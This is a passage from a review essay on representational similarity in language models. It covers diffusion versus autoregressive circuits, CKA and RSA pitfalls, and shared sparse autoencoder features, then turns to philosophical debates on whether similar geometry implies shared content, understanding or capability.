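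Catruna and Radoi tested this account by intervening on the diffusion models. In two-layer models, removing the main head for left neighbours lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the one for right neighbours lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. They also tested the models on text where one earlier passage matched the left neighbour and another matched the right, and the two passages supported different answers. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling either head moved the prediction towards the answer supported by the neighbour on the other side, as the proposed circuit implies.

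The diffusion models also compute the share of the text that is hidden, a quantity with no counterpart in an autoregressive model. After the first attention layer, a linear probe could estimate this share from the state at a single position, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91. When Catruna and Radoi copied the relevant direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model's predictions became less certain, on average by about 40% of the difference in uncertainty between the two texts. An equally large change in a random direction had little effect, so the models use this information.

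The circuit experiments used versions of the diffusion models without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each state. Catruna and Radoi relied on earlier studies for the autoregressive circuit. They did not measure how similar the two types of model were, so their results show a difference in use but do not establish that the representations were similar.

### How representations change from layer to layer

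Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, looked at the representations of three larger models: Qwen2.5, Dream and LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained from scratch. For every token $i$, they measured how much each layer $l$ changes the direction of its representation:

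$$\mathrm{sim}_l = \frac{h_l^{(i)} \cdot h_{l+1}^{(i)}}{\lVert h_l^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}^{(i)}\rVert}$$

In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers, then fell. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's despite Dream's diffusion training. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similarly smooth progression in LLaDA with CKA, so the LLaDA result does not depend on comparing tokens one at a time.

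Goel and colleagues then skipped some of the layers that changed the representation least. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 83% to 97% of its original accuracy on four tests of mathematics and programming, while Qwen2.5 kept 3% to 6%. LLaDA therefore depends less on those layers, as its plateau suggested.

The results for Dream are harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues report that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5 when they skipped four or more layers, but they compared the base version of Dream with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. When both models are instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5 is more robust. With four layers skipped, it kept an average of 43% of its accuracy, while Dream kept 29%.

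This measure compares layers within one model, not representations between models. Applying the same rotation to every layer of Qwen2.5 would change each vector but not the profile. Qwen2.5 and Dream could therefore have similar profiles however similar or different their representations are. The profiles do show that two models can change their representations at a similar rate from layer to layer and still rely on very different edges, as Kong and colleagues found that these two do on Countdown.

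Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, come closer to holding the representations fixed. They converted autoregressive Qwen3 models into diffusion models and added a penalty whenever the new model's states differed in direction from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \text{average of } 1 - \cos\big(h_D(\tilde{x}),\, h_{AR}(x)\big)$$

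The average covers every layer and position. The original model receives the complete text $x$, while the diffusion model receives $\tilde{x}$, in which some tokens are hidden. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the penalty raised the share of programming problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 31.1% to 40.5%. Peng and colleagues could also freeze the embeddings and MLPs during conversion without losing quality, so that most of the adapting happened in the attention layers.

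The experiment suggests that a diffusion model can work well with states close to those of an autoregressive model. Peng and colleagues go further and suggest that linguistic representations are universal regardless of generation order. But they imposed the similarity through the loss, and they tested the result on programming. They also did not compare circuits, so it is unknown whether the aligned model uses the preserved information as the original does. Repeating Kong and colleagues' analysis on these models would test this directly.

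### Which differences come from the training objective?

The differences that Catruna and Radoi found are the safest to attribute to diffusion training, because their two types of model had the same architecture and training text. But the direction of attention changed along with the training objective. A diffusion model attends to text on both sides, which by itself makes it possible to copy from later text. To separate the two causes, one could train a third model to restore hidden tokens using only the text on their left. If its first layer still had to add information about the left neighbour at the hidden position, the cause would be the hidden token rather than attention to both sides.

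The diffusion models may also have done worse with left context because they learned from fewer predictions. Catruna and Radoi trained them only on hidden positions, which under their schedule make up about 36% of the text on average. An autoregressive model learns from a prediction at nearly every position, so it made almost three times as many predictions in the same number of steps. The diffusion models also had to divide the same number of heads between left and right context.

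*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) matched its models on data and amount of computation, but they still differed in the direction of attention, and the diffusion model had an extra component that indicates how far the filling-in process has gone. Catruna and Radoi's models lacked that component and learned to estimate the share of tokens that were hidden. This estimate depends on there being hidden tokens, so it is a consequence of the masked task, but other masked models may not learn it.

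Kong and colleagues' results show the combined effect of a conversion that changed the training data, the way the model generates text and the course of training along with the objective. The researchers decline to attribute the differences to any one of these. Further training of any kind might have changed some of the top edges. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen2.5 trained further on next-token prediction with Dream's training data. If its circuits stayed close to the original's while Dream's did not, that would strengthen the case that the change in objective and attention was responsible.

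The contrast between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 is even weaker evidence, because separate groups trained the two models on different data. Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundant early layers to the diffusion objective, but they had only one large diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 suggests that the starting weights continue to affect this profile even when the later training objective differs.

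### Similarity on hard and easy problems

Models trained with the same objective may also use similar representations differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 autoregressive language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 questions, drawn equally from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They compared the models' states at the last token of each question, mostly across the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

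Usama and Chang grouped the questions by how many of the 14 models answered correctly. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard questions, which at most four models got right, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten got right. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard questions. They argue that this contradicts the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they take to predict that models are most similar where they succeed.

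Several findings in the same study limit this conclusion. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models in the same test, so a high score need not reflect anything the models learned. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of the untrained models to their shared architecture. Part of it may instead come from the bias that Gröger and colleagues identified, in which wide representations get high CKA scores when there are few inputs. That bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the untrained models also had higher nearest-neighbour overlap than the trained models (0.592 compared with 0.435).

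The pattern also varied with the subject:

| Type of question | CKA on hard questions minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The effect is clear in two of the four subjects, negligible in one and reversed in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing. The networks that learned modular addition give reason for caution because they combined numbers in measurably different ways even on a much simpler task.

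For the other subjects, Usama and Chang propose that hard questions make attention more diffuse, so that models with different strategies end up averaging over the same text. They measured diffuseness by entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly. In six models, entropy correlated with "difficulty" at −0.41 to −0.48. If a higher difficulty value means a harder question, this contradicts the explanation. The correlation fits only if the value is the number of models that answered correctly, which is how the study grouped its questions. Longer questions also allow higher entropy, so a difference in length between hard and easy questions could produce such a correlation. The researchers did not test whether changing the attention patterns would change CKA.

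### Similarity before and after the "decision"

The largest difference Usama and Chang found was between layers. CKA averaged 0.875 before what they call the decision stage and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process their inputs similarly but produce their outputs differently.

However, they locate the decision at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The model may not have chosen an answer by that layer. All the states also come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so the comparison is between earlier and later layers and does not directly measure what happens as a model writes its answer. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers".

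If the drop in CKA is real, it could mean that the models use similar early states differently. The subject model and the nearest-noun model could show a similar drop, because they start from identical states and their later layers prepare different verbs. But a drop can have other causes. The earlier states may already have differed in a way that hardly affects CKA, like the missing grammatical number in the example where CKA was 0.99. The models also have different vocabularies, and their last layers may encode the same intended answer differently. An interchange intervention could help distinguish these cases by showing whether changing the same early information has the same effect on both models' answers.

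### Does information about correctness affect the answers?

Usama and Chang intervened on one piece of information, whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict this from one model's states, then used the probe to predict another model's successes. The average accuracy was 66%.

Shuffled labels gave 55% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, and the probe's advantage over that baseline was only about three percentage points. The models were also more accurate on some subjects than others, so a probe might gain a few points just by recognising the type of question. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe trained on states of one width can read the states of a model with a different width. The result is at most weak evidence that the models share a signal of correctness.

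Usama and Chang tested whether the models use the signal by removing the directions that the probes read and counting how many answers changed. On the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5% of answers changed, which is one answer out of 70 if the test covered every model on every question. In a larger test with eight models, on questions that at least ten of the 14 had answered correctly, 5.5% changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

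The removal may have been incomplete, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no property uses only one direction, and Elazar and colleagues had to remove many directions for each property they studied. Usama and Chang do not report whether a new probe could still predict correctness after the removal. They also do not report the effect of removing random directions, so it is unclear whether even the 5.5% is specific to correctness.

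The choice of information has a more basic problem. Whether a model will answer correctly is a fact about its performance, and the model need not use that fact to produce the answer. Suppose a model works out that 17 + 25 is 42, and its state also indicates that the sum is easy. Removing the information that the sum is easy should leave the answer at 42. The model might use that information for something else, such as expressing confidence or deciding whether to check the result, but Usama and Chang measured only changes in the answer. To find out whether models use the same information to produce their answers, an experimenter would have to intervene on that information, such as the two numbers or their sum.

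The test therefore cannot support a general claim that the structure shared between models has no effect on their behaviour. Steering directions have been transferred successfully between models, which suggests that some shared structure does affect behaviour, at least where the map between the models came from texts about a different concept.

### Features shared between models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that shared structure can carry much of what models need to predict the next token. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a model's state as a weighted sum of a few directions. Each direction belongs to a feature, which researchers try to label by finding the texts that activate it most. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each model, but Ognev and colleagues trained one set of features for four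 autoregressive models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

Every model has its own maps into and out of the shared features. For model $m$, the approximation is

$$\hat{h}_m = b_m + \sum_{i \in I} a_{m,i}\, d_{m,i}$$

where $I$ is the set of active features, $a_{m,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that model, and $d_{m,i}$ is the model's own direction for it. The shared features accounted for 80% of the variation in the models' states on average, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders.

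Ognev and colleagues then replaced each model's state with its approximation and ran the later layers on it. For comparison, they replaced the state with its average, which removes everything specific to the text. The approximation avoided 95.7% of the damage that the average did to next-token prediction, almost the same as the 96.3% for separate autoencoders. The later layers therefore retain most of their ability to predict the next token when given a state built from the shared features.

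Models can share features that differ in importance and role from one model to another. The training rewarded agreement between models, because each model's feature strengths also had to reconstruct the other models' states. When the researchers tested next-token prediction, they replaced each model's state with an approximation built from that model's own feature strengths. In the agreement example, the subject model and the nearest-noun model could share one feature for a plural subject and another for a plural nearest noun. Replacing either model's state with a good approximation would leave its choice of verb unchanged, even though the two models rely on different features. Switching off the plural-subject feature in both models would reveal the difference.

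## Does a similar geometry give two systems the same content?

Researchers who find similar representations in two models often say the models represent the same things. This is a claim about content, which is what an internal state is about. A state about the subject of a sentence and a state about the noun nearest the verb differ in content, even if the two states always occur together. Philosophers argued in the 1990s about whether similarly arranged states must have similar content, and one of today's standard similarity scores grew out of that argument.

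### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that the brain represents things as patterns of activity across its neurons. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron's activity. Churchland identified a concept with a position or region in such a space, and considered concepts that lie close together similar. He illustrated this with a three-dimensional space for faces, in which one dimension might be the width of the nose, but he thought the brain's real space for faces probably had at least twenty dimensions.

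Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked how two people could share a concept on Churchland's theory, since no two people have the same neurons or the same beliefs. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they imagine one person who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara. The theory defines similarity only between concepts that have positions on the same dimensions, so it doesn't define how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are.

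Fodor and Lepore also asked where the dimensions get their content. If the concept of a face gets its content from a position on the nose-width dimension, that dimension cannot get its content from its relation to faces. As they understood him, Churchland answered that causal links to the world fix the content of the dimensions. They replied that if causal links to red things can make a state about redness, causal links to dogs could make a state about dogs, and the state's position in the space would then contribute nothing to its content.

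### Comparing distances instead of positions

In a 2000 paper, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks with different numbers of units. They compared how the points in each network's activation space lay relative to one another, so they did not have to match individual units. Their networks learned from the same data but differed in their sensory encodings and numbers of hidden units. The networks still divided up their activation spaces in similar ways, and Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had learned similar internal representations. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives a short history of this work.

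Churchland, who knew the work before its publication, called it "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. He argued that two people need only similar concepts, not identical ones, and that researchers could now measure that similarity even between brains with different numbers of neurons.

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, the dimensions are neurons, and a position gives the activity of each. In a semantic space, the dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight, and a position gives what someone believes about a thing. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces. Their method can show that two brains are in similarly arranged states, but showing that those states have similar content requires a further argument.

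Two people's semantic spaces can match on some dimensions even though their concepts differ. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that these people have similar concepts of a rock. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* adds a case in which two people give dogs the same coordinates but think quite different things about them, because the dimensions differ. One person places dogs at "small" for size and "medium" for speed, while the other places them at "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness.

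The objection also applies to distances. In the agreement example, the four sentence openings form a square whose two axes are the subject's number and the nearest noun's number. Reflecting the square in one diagonal swaps "The keys to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinets" and leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances alone do not determine which corner is which. Researchers solve this by giving both systems the same labelled inputs, but then the experiment, rather than the geometry, connects each point to a sentence. The labels also leave open which property of the sentence a state is about.

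Fodor and Lepore worried more generally about replacing identity with similarity, because things are always similar in some particular respect, and which respect it is may matter. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it is much like the same landscape without one, but an animal needs to tell them apart. Overall similarity scores can also miss important differences. In one case, CKA between two models was 0.99 although one had lost information about the subject's grammatical number.

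These arguments show that similar geometry does not guarantee similar content, though it could still be evidence of similar content. Fodor and Lepore concede that nobody else has a workable account of when two people share a concept, so Churchland's failure to provide one does not favour a rival theory.

### Different features with the same distances

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) brought the comparison of distances into neuroscience with *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Their method (RSA) correlates the distances between inputs in one system with the distances between the same inputs in the other, so researchers don't have to match the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain recording.

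Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that two systems can get a high score even if they respond to different features of the inputs. Their simplest example uses points on a plane. A "distance" system treats two inputs as similar if they are close together, and an "angle" system treats them as similar if they lie in the same direction from the origin:

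$$\text{distance: } e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{angle: } \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

Each dataset contains two clusters of 50 points. The last two columns of the table compare the centres of the clusters.

| Dataset | Cluster centres | Distance apart | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

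In dataset A, both systems separate the clusters, and their geometries are highly correlated. In dataset B, the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the distance system separates them clearly, and the correlation is low even though neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement on dataset A a mimic effect, and the dependence of the correlation on the dataset a modulation effect.

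They then trained image classifiers on images with a small marker added, either a single pixel or a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, whose position gave away the image's category. These networks classified almost perfectly when the marker was present and were close to chance without it, so they had learned to rely on it. Ordinary networks performed equally well with and without the marker.

The markers produced high RSA scores when their positions reflected which categories the comparison system represented similarly. For example, if that system represented dogs and cats similarly, the researchers put the dog and cat markers close together. The table gives the results for images with markers.

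| Comparison system | Images | How the researchers placed the markers | RSA score of the marker networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary image classifier | 10 categories | To match the classifier's distances between categories (correlation above 0.90) | About as high as between two ordinary classifiers |
| Visual cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images in 8 categories | To match the monkeys' distances between categories | No significant difference from ordinary classifiers (p = 0.38) |
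| Human visual cortex | 910 images in 6 categories | By hand, with animate categories together and faces together | No significant difference from ordinary classifiers (p = 0.65) |

Scores were significantly lower when the markers' positions did not follow the comparison system's distances or, in the human experiment, when they were random.

The markers' layout controlled the similarity score, which suggests that the marker network's distances came from the markers. Dujmović and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that the marker network and the ordinary classifier had learned the same representation and differed only in their readouts, as in the earlier example of two networks with the same hidden states and uncorrelated outputs. If that were so, they argue, the score would not depend on where the markers were.

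The human experiment matters most for existing research because the researchers placed the markers using only the usual hierarchy, in which faces and bodies are animate and artefacts are not. They used no brain data. Many features of natural images probably follow the same hierarchy, since dogs are more like cats than aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as shape. A network that relied on texture could therefore match a brain that relies on shape.

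However, Dujmović and colleagues planted these markers, and they acknowledge that their results do not show whether natural confounds explain the similarities in earlier studies. This is at odds with their statement elsewhere that mistaken inferences about mechanism are "not just possible but also probable". The brain recordings also came from the original images, which had no markers. The last two experiments therefore show that systems responding to different features can have matching geometries, but not how often this happens when both systems are given the same natural images.

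Their main remedy is to test systems on more varied images, including sets in which the suspected features are uncorrelated. Researchers can also calculate the distances that a specific hypothesis predicts, such as the hypothesis that brightness alone determines the geometry, and check whether the measured distances fit.

### Could content simply be geometry?

One can resist the conclusion by adopting holism, the view that a state gets its content from its relations to the system's other states. Two systems with the same pattern of distances then represent the same things by definition. Dujmović and colleagues mention several researchers who hold views of this kind, including Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that language models capture important aspects of meaning if meaning arises from relations among states.

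Holism makes the inference from geometry to content valid, but the modulation effect remains a problem. The same two systems can match on one set of images and not on another, so a holist would have to say which inputs count. The definition also leaves out facts that psychologists often want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises a balloon by its shape or by its shine.

### Rival contents that occur together

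If geometry does not fix content, causation might, but the view that a state is about whatever causes it faces Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose that a state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "dog or horse-in-poor-light", and it can never be mistaken. The causal chain also does not single out the dog, because the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina are causes of the state too.

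Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for it is that different models have similar geometries, which reflect how activations vary with the inputs. If two features always vary together in the inputs, this evidence cannot favour one over the other as the content. Landau and Keren accept that models may be converging on useful statistical structure. They object to the further conclusion that models increasingly represent reality itself, because that requires an account of what the models' states are about.

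They also present a study by Gröger and colleagues as evidence that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. That study found that wide representations can get high similarity scores by chance, which is a different problem. Subtracting chance similarity, as Gröger and colleagues did, would not correct for a real correlation between shape and texture, which would persist however many images one collected from the same source.

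The same ambiguity arises in neuroscience. Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation* that a natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex. From that fact alone, the area could be detecting scenes, edges or even images on computer screens. Neuroscientists narrow the options by testing simpler parts of the stimulus on their own. They can also fit statistical models that estimate each feature's separate contribution, but the models may omit the feature that matters.

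### Content that depends on use

Many philosophers respond to the disjunction problem by looking at what a state does as well as what causes it. Teleosemantic theories, associated especially with Ruth Millikan, tie a state's content to its function. If a state has the function of guiding an animal's responses to dogs, it is about dogs even when a horse triggers it, in which case the animal has mistaken the horse for a dog. On these theories, content depends partly on the later processes that use the state, which philosophers call its consumers.

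In the classical versions, evolution gives states their functions, which would exclude artificial networks. Landau and Keren turn instead to Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from feedback can also give states functions. Trained networks have learned in this way. On this account, the training objective could affect content because it determines what counts as success.

However, a representation's function does not always settle what it represents. Suppose the nearest-noun model learned from text in which the two nouns nearly always agreed in number. The coordinate that controls the verb follows the nearest noun, but training rewarded verbs that agree with the subject. One could say that the coordinate represents the nearest noun's number and the readout uses it for the wrong purpose, or that it represents the subject's number and is wrong whenever the nouns differ. An interchange intervention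 would show what the coordinate responds to and controls, but both descriptions fit those facts.

In a 2007 book, William Ramsey set a "job description" for representations. To count as one, a state must do representational work in the system, and reliably reacting to something in the world is not enough. Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, draws on this literature for her own list of requirements. A representation must have a function in the system and be capable of misrepresenting. The system must use it in a way that helps explain behaviour, and its content must be explainable in physical terms.

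Poldrack argues that the internal states of artificial networks represent the world. He reasons that the world has too many possible states for any system to memorise the right response to each, so an intelligent system needs internal states that reflect the world's structure. This is a reason to expect some representations in any capable network, but it does not show which property a particular state represents, or whether two capable networks rely on the same properties.

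Fodor and Lepore's reply to Churchland gives an example of why use matters. Suppose the function of a pattern of activity in a small brain is to make the animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep all the connections between them, the pattern may no longer make the animal flee, or have any effect at all, because its effects depend on which other neurons it reaches.

### "Representation with a capital R"

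Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, use "representation" for the way a system encodes information and "Representation" for encoded information that the system uses. RSA measures the encoding. They argue that to study use, researchers have to specify how later stages read the information and then disturb the system to test that hypothesis. For example, the face area of the human brain contains enough information to tell houses from chairs, but that information would not count as Representation if the brain did not use it to recognise them.

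Prince and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models of the face area's average response in one person. Both models predict the response from the same layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. One uses ridge regression, which tends to spread the weights over many units, while the other, a sparse model, allows only positive weights and tends to use few units. The models were about equally accurate on 1,000 new images. Prince and colleagues then disabled the 1% of that layer's units to which each model gave the most weight, and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The losses from the two sets of units had a correlation of only 0.149. Disabling the sparse model's units impaired recognition of several categories whose photographs often include faces, such as trombones and balance beams, while disabling the ridge model's units affected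 others, such as container ships.

Both models start from the same layer, so no difference in geometry could explain this result. The experiment shows that models that predict brain activity equally well can differ in which units they identify as important. It provides weaker evidence about the brain, because the damage was to AlexNet and because a 1% cut-off probably captures less of the ridge model's weight, which is more widely spread.

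Prince and colleagues also explain why a similarity score that ignores rotation can miss differences in use. Many networks pass on only positive activations. Suppose a state is (2, 1) in one network and (−2, −1) in another, and all their other states differ by the same half-turn. The distances between states are the same in both networks, but a ReLU passes on (2, 1) from the first network and (0, 0) from the second. The second network would need different weights before the ReLU to preserve the information.

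### Similarity as provisional evidence

Roskies defends the use of RSA in brain imaging, which estimates activity from blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing millions of neurons. Experimenters define these blocks, which have no causal powers of their own, so she calls their activity a "proxy vehicle", a stand-in for the neural states that carry the content. She calls the structures that RSA finds "provisional representations". They have many features of a representation, but she holds that researchers still need other methods to establish that the brain uses them.

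She gives several reasons for taking them seriously. Comparing successive stages of visual processing can indicate what the brain computes between them. Representations of faces do not cluster in early visual areas, but they do in a later one. At a still later stage, the pattern for a given face no longer depends on which way the head is turned, so the brain has presumably worked out the person's identity between those last two stages. Geometry can also predict behaviour. In a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues, individual differences in the representational geometry of familiar objects predicted differences in how similar people judged those objects to be.

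Roskies also argues that psychologists routinely accept less direct evidence. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler found that the time people need to decide whether two drawings show the same object increases in proportion to the angle between them. Many psychologists inferred that people rotate a mental image, although reaction times do not show where or how the brain stores it. RSA at least identifies a region to investigate. Roskies grants, however, that the representation inferred from reaction times is supposed to cause the behaviour, whereas many RSA studies do not measure behaviour.

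How strongly a similar geometry supports shared content depends on what else connects the two systems. Roskies relies on a 2008 finding that pictures of objects have a similar representational geometry in humans and monkeys. Dujmović and colleagues got a network that relied on one pixel to match human data from the same study as well as ordinary networks do. But humans and monkeys have closely related visual systems, which is an independent reason to expect similar mechanisms, and there is no such reason for the pixel network. The pixel experiments therefore weaken the evidence from humans and monkeys less than they weaken evidence from systems with no such connection.

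Roskies thinks the most serious gap in the evidence from RSA is that it shows information is present but does not offer even a proxy for whether later processes use it. She notes that causality is relatively easy to evaluate in artificial networks, unlike in brain imaging. Researchers who compare two language models therefore have less reason to stop at measuring similarity.

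## What does convergence across training objectives show about understanding or capability?

When models trained on different objectives reach similar representations, they have evidently acquired similar information despite their different training. This does not show that they understand the same things or have the same abilities, because understanding and ability also depend on how each model uses the information.

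### The argument and its missing premises

The argument from convergence to understanding or capability runs as follows:

1. Models trained on different objectives reach similar representations.
2. Models with similar representations have the same knowledge.
3. Models with the same knowledge understand the same things and can do the same things.

Huh and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss their hypothesis's implications. They suggest that if models are converging on an accurate model of reality, larger models should produce fewer falsehoods, and a language model should have some grounding in the visual world even if it has never trained on images. Bangachev and colleagues write that access to the true representations of objects, if such representations exist, "would seem difficult to separate from general intelligence".

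If "knowledge" means information an observer could decode, the second step is plausible for models whose representations match closely, but the third step does not follow, since a model may hold information it never uses. If it means information the model itself uses, the third step is more plausible, but similar representations no longer establish the second step. The conclusion about understanding therefore needs the premise that both models use the shared information in whatever way understanding requires. The conclusion about capability needs the premise that each model's own readout turns the information into correct outputs.

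Much of the evidence also shows that capable models are similar, which does not imply that similar models are capable. Huh and colleagues found that strong vision models resemble one another, but Usama and Chang's untrained language models also resembled one another.

The result closest to the argument is that language models that aligned better with DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on a test of common sense and a test of mathematics. Common sense scores rose steadily with alignment, while mathematics scores rose more suddenly. But larger and better-trained models tend to have both higher alignment and higher scores, so this correlation does not show that alignment produces the ability. It also does not show that two equally aligned models are equally able.

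### Why there may be few ways to succeed

The best case for the argument is that hard problems have few solutions. As Yamins and Nayebi explain, Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 that the harder a network's task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely it is that any two solutions are alike in important respects. Huh and colleagues give two more reasons to expect convergence. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them, and networks tend to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the training data equally well.

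Huh and colleagues also note that next-token prediction amounts to many tasks at once. To continue whatever text it is given, a model has to complete sums, recall facts and make verbs agree with their subjects. A model trained to restore hidden tokens has to solve many of the same problems, so two objectives that look different may make similar demands. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) likewise attributes convergence mainly to the variety and coverage of the tasks. Huh and colleagues had suggested that energy limits might make specialised systems diverge, but the 2024 paper argues that models can converge despite such limits, provided that their tasks together cover the structure underlying the data.

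For one kind of objective, Huh and colleagues prove that convergence should occur. A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $P(a)$ is how often $a$ occurs overall, $P(a \mid b)$ is how often it occurs near $b$, and $c$ is a constant. If $a$ is four times as common near $b$ as elsewhere, the first term is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. The captions then occur together exactly as often as the images do, so a learner trained on images and a learner trained on captions arrive at the same similarities, apart from the constant.

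In a small test, colour representations based on which colours occur together in images came close to the way people perceive colours, and so did those learned from text. However, Huh and colleagues accept that the assumption about events is unrealistic. A picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption always leaves out some of what a photograph shows.

Even where the proof applies, it concerns only the similarities between observations, not what a model does with them.

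The argument could extend to how models use their representations if models contained only what they needed. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2026 result by Nayebi showing that if two minimal systems perform almost as well as possible on the same tasks, an invertible map must connect them. Such systems presumably use most of the information they hold. But the result does not show how they use it, and it applies only to systems that perform the same tasks.

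Large language models do not seem to be minimal in this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that these models acquire many mechanisms for the same task and run them in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that its last digit is 5.

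Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model whose weights matter little for most inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still mostly reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. The argument from few solutions might therefore apply to a core of widely used mechanisms but not to the rest of the model. Usama and Chang's exception for mathematics, where models were more similar on the questions that most of them got right, would be consistent with this if confirmed.

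### Understanding as correct behaviour

Whether two converged models have the same understanding depends on what understanding requires. On a behavioural standard, a system understands a subject if it responds correctly across a wide enough range of situations. Two models that always respond alike meet this standard equally well, however different their internal states are. Under this standard, convergence could at most help predict how a model will respond to untested inputs.

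In a well-known objection from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that answers every question by looking it up in an enormous table. The machine behaves as an intelligent person would but seems to understand nothing.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, raise a more practical difficulty. Economists and decision theorists can find out what a person believes by offering a choice between bets, such as a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it does not. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want one. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since models only produced text and did not plan far ahead. This objection has weakened since 2024, as developers have built models into agents that carry out long tasks, but the problem of Block's machine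 remains.

### Understanding as internal structure

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp the connections within it, and they look for those connections inside the model. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding, in which one internal feature responds to the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
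- State-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects such features into facts and may update them as a situation changes.
- Principled understanding, in which a compact circuit replaces a store of memorised cases. Their main example is a network that learned modular addition.

Convergence is more relevant to this standard, because similar geometry is some evidence of similar connections. Othello-GPT, for example, is a small language model trained to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello. It was never shown a board, but linear probes can recover the state of every square from its activations almost perfectly. The directions for neighbouring squares also lie close together, though part of this pattern may come from the probing method, since a weaker version appears even with random projections of the moves. Beckmann and Queloz report that Yuan and Søgaard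 found strikingly similar board representations in larger models with different architectures. This makes it less likely that the internal board is a peculiarity of one network.

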